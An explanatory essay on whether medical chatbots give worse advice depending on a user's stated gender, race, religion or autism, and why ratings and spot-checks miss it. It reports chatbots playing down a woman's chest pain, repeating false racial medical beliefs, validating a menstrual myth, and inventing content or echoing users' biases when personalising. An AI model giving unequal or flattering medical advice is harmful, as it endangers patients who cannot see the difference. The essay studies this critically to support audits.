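A user who asks a chatbot about chest pain doesn't see what it would have told someone of another gender or religion, so even a careful reader usually can't tell whether stating their identity changed the advice.

### Two answers with the same rating

Suppose a man and a woman, both 45, tell a chatbot that their chest has felt tight since the morning and that the pain spreads to the left arm. The chatbot tells the man to call an ambulance, but it tells the woman that stress is a likely cause and that she should see a doctor this week. Both answers are clear and polite, and both users rate them 4 out of 5. The company compares ratings by gender, finds an average of 4 for each, and sees no problem.

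Real ratings would probably differ a little, because readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment trusted inaccurate AI answers 0.20 points less than accurate ones. Suppose the chatbot wrongly plays down the pain for 10% of men and 30% of women, and users rate correct advice 4.0 on average and wrong advice 3.8.

| Users | Share given wrong advice | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 3.98 |
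| Women | 30% | 3.94 |

Three times as many women as men get dangerous advice, but the average ratings differ by only 0.04 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the company would need about 10,000 ratings from each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in ratings. It still wouldn't know the cause, because women might rate chatbots more strictly.

### What would reveal the difference

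A user can check by asking the same question again in a new conversation, with memory off and the identity changed or left out. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), one of the autistic adults interviewed recommended asking both with and without mentioning autism. But chatbots' answers also vary at random, so a single repeat is weak evidence that the identity changed the answer, and some differences are warranted. Repeating the question is also impractical in an emergency, such as when someone has chest pain.

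A doctor who read only the answer given to the woman could recognise that it was unsafe, but could not tell that her gender had changed it. If one answer recommended an appointment tomorrow and the other an appointment within three days, a doctor who read them separately might approve both.

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had experts compare pairs of answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The questions in each pair differed only in the person's identity or another detail, such as location. For each pair, they judged whether the ideal answers should differ, whether the actual answers did, and whether the pair showed bias. For 102 pairs based on hand-written questions, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of their ratings and health equity specialists in 18.3% of theirs.

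Experts also miss errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged the answer. Most reviewers also did not flag answers that recommended the old race-based formulas for kidney function. An audit with many matched pairs and repeated runs can reveal patterns that individual reviewers miss, but only for the complaints and identities it includes.

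*AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports that four in ten US adults said being able to compare AI health information with other information would make them more confident in it. The woman with chest pain could learn from a reliable medical website that she needs an ambulance, but not that the chatbot would have told a man to call one.

### How trust differs between groups

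Surveys suggest that women trust medical AI slightly less than men do. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.9% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information. Women's odds of trusting it were 0.80 times men's (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85), so if 46% of men trusted it, about 41% of women would.

*But it sounded confident*, an experiment on chatbots' medical advice, found no significant effect of gender on trust. Its trust estimates for women and men differed by only 0.14 points, while inaccurate advice lowered trust by about 2 points. Shekar and colleagues found a much smaller drop, so users probably notice errors more when they are obvious.

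There is less data on ethnicity. Pew Research Center found that Asian adults were more positive than other Americans about chatbots for social and mental health support, but its August 2026 report gives helpfulness ratings for chatbots' health information only for all users combined. No known survey breaks down trust in AI health advice or its perceived helpfulness by religion.

*Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 2,039 Americans and found that people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust their health system to use AI responsibly (odds ratio 0.66). The question was about hospitals and clinics, though, and people who distrust those may trust a chatbot more.

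Some LGBTQ+ people consider chatbots unbiased. At least nine of the 73 people surveyed by Hobbs and colleagues described them as unbiased, neutral, logical or objective, and only two gave social bias as a reason to avoid them. A lesbian in a religious rural area preferred "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to people she knew. It may judge her less than her neighbours would, but she hadn't seen what it tells straight users. Only 33.3% of transgender respondents felt positive about chatbots in general, compared with 72.5% of other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else.

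Differences in trust between groups may partly reflect who uses chatbots. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. If those rates held in two groups, but 40% of one and 20% of the other had used it, overall trust would be about 38% in the first group and 28% in the second, even if users in both had the same experiences with chatbots.

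Pfohl and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because all the raters judged answers from the same set. Consumers reported bias more often than physicians or equity specialists did. Black consumers reported it significantly more often than white consumers, and younger people more often than older people, but men and women did not differ significantly. Black raters may recognise bias that others miss, or may be readier to report it when unsure. Either way, a company could get different results from the same answers by changing who rates them.

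High trust matters most when people act on it. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey that recruited through social media, found that men and people with more trust in AI were more likely to report avoiding a medical visit. In a 2024 survey of 2,034 Australian adults, 61% of those who had asked ChatGPT about health had asked at least one higher-risk question, one that would normally need a clinician's advice. *Who is most likely to turn to ChatGPT for health information?* (Tsirtsakis, 2025) reported that the share was 95% among users born in non-English-speaking countries. Only 187 respondents had used ChatGPT for health, so the subgroup figures are rough.

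### How women in Pakistan judged a menstrual-health chatbot

Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, studied how users decide whether to trust a chatbot. They built one for questions about menstruation and gave it to 13 women aged 18 to 22 at public colleges in Lahore. It ran on WhatsApp, used GPT-4o, and drew on answers that a gynaecologist had checked. The women exchanged 403 messages with it over two weeks. Five wrote in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters), five mixed Urdu with English, and three used only English.

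One woman greeted the chatbot with "AOA", short for the Islamic greeting *Assalamu alaikum*. A model can infer from this greeting that the user is Muslim, but the researchers did not test whether the greeting changed the answers.

The women valued being able to ask questions that they couldn't ask in front of their mothers or a doctor. The chatbot's apparent gender also mattered to some of them. Urdu verbs can show the speaker's gender, and the chatbot used feminine forms such as "karungi" ("I will do"), although nobody had instructed it to. These forms are no evidence that the medical advice is right, but one woman had hesitated to ask personal questions until she noticed them. Her reaction makes sense, since most women in Pakistan prefer a female gynaecologist, partly for religious reasons.

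Several women checked the answers on Google. One looked up a single answer, found the same name for the condition, and concluded that the chatbot's other answers would be correct too. Others trusted advice that matched what doctors or relatives had told them. When the chatbot recommended ibuprofen for a friend's pain, one woman asked her sister before passing the advice on.

Such checks can catch false statements but are poor at catching unequal advice. A user can confirm on Google that ibuprofen relieves period pain, but not whether the chatbot would have told a different user with the same pain to see a doctor. The researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and found no harmful or clinically inaccurate answers, so the study can't show how often the women's checks would have caught a mistake.

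### Whether people prefer tailored answers

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that personalising health chatbots improves satisfaction and engagement. However, a chatbot can personalise an answer without using the person's identity.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, had 50 people without medical training read six summaries of medical research, three of them written by experts. For the other three, readers first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary that responded to what they had asked. Readers understood these personalised summaries better and rated them higher. But they always read the experts' summaries first, and asking questions may itself have helped them understand. Because the personalisation was based on readers' questions, the result doesn't show that people want a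 chatbot to mention their race or religion.

In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), two users of a health-counselling system found its advice more valuable because it referred to their own diary entries. Another user was told to seek support from friends and family, although socialising exhausted them, which shows that advice based on someone's own data can still rest on a wrong assumption about them.

The closest evidence on stated identity comes from Wohn and colleagues, who tested social advice rather than medical advice. They collected 345,000 answers from six older models to dilemmas such as whether to join colleagues for drinks. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining such invitations 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned being autistic and 15.5% of the time otherwise. The researchers then showed 11 autistic adults how the advice changed.

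Their reactions differed, and the same person could welcome one answer and dislike another. One person appreciated the cautious advice because they didn't want a chatbot to push them into burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from pursuing a romantic interest. Several found the answers for autistic users more specific and practical, but some also found them stereotyped or clinical. Most said they would still mention autism when asking for this kind of advice.

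Many participants suspected bias when they saw bar charts of how often the recommendations changed, but judged the models more kindly after reading the models' reasons. One participant had expected condescension but found that the explanation was about the autistic person's comfort. The reasons may have been good, or merely persuasive. Ordinary users see the explanation without the chart, so they are likely to judge the advice more favourably than they would if they saw both.

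One participant suggested describing relevant traits instead of stating a diagnosis. This could also work for medical questions. "I'm fasting this month and take insulin" gives a chatbot more useful information than "I'm Muslim", and leaves less room for assumptions.

### When pleasing advice is medically worse

Tailoring is welcome when it makes sound advice easier to understand or follow, or adds a fact that matters to the person. It is harmful if the user likes the answer better but gets worse care. The woman with chest pain might appreciate a warm reply about how much stress women carry, and stay at home because of it.

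Shahnawaz and colleagues give examples of both too much and too little adaptation. In workshops before they built their chatbot, they asked ChatGPT whether "filthy" menstrual blood stays inside the body, a local myth. One answer advised the user to consult a doctor if filthy blood remained inside. By adopting the user's terms, ChatGPT made the myth sound like a medical problem.

Their own chatbot made the opposite mistake. A user asked whether dental medicine had increased her bleeding because it was "warm". She was referring to *taseer*, a traditional idea that foods and medicines have heating or cooling qualities. The chatbot took the word literally and replied that medicines are not warm. It correctly mentioned that some drugs affect clotting, but did not address her belief. A better answer would have acknowledged what she meant and then explained how a drug can cause bleeding.

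Some users also like a chatbot to agree with them. Several of Hobbs and colleagues' respondents valued having their feelings validated, while others complained that chatbots only tell people what they want to hear. In Chan and colleagues' tests of five models, personalisation could increase invented content and the reinforcement of users' existing biases. Empathy can likewise make an answer feel more personal but less accurate when the chatbot assumes a cause.

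In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put four questions about quitting smoking to six models on behalf of 12 invented users, who differed in life stage, expertise and smoking history, and found that the advice depended on who seemed to be asking. To separate the two kinds of tailoring, they propose an instruction that sets a "factual floor", the core medical facts that every user should receive when relevant, and lets the tone, vocabulary and framing vary. In the chest pain example, the floor would include calling an ambulance. A chatbot could also mention the woman's stress, but not in place of that advice.

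### The experiment nobody has run

No known study has both varied a stated identity in medical questions and asked ordinary users to rate the resulting advice. Several come close.

| Study | What varied | Subject | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues, paired answers | Identity or other context | Medicine | Physicians and equity specialists |
| Callihoo and colleagues | Sexual orientation or gender identity | Mental health | The researchers |
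| Wohn and colleagues | Stated autism | Social life | 11 autistic adults |
| Chan and colleagues | Expert-written or personalised summary | Medical research | 50 lay readers |

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) also had users rate answers to health questions, some of which mentioned age, sex or race. It tested how well AI systems personalised their answers, but not how users' ratings changed when only the stated identity changed.

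Researchers could fill the gap with matched pairs of answers to questions where clinicians agree that identity is irrelevant. They would randomly assign each participant to read and rate one answer from a pair, so that differences in trust between groups would not distort the comparison. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, about 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference. Clinicians would rate the same answers for medical quality. Participants would then read the other answer and rate their original one again, which would show how much their first rating depended on not having the other answer for comparison.
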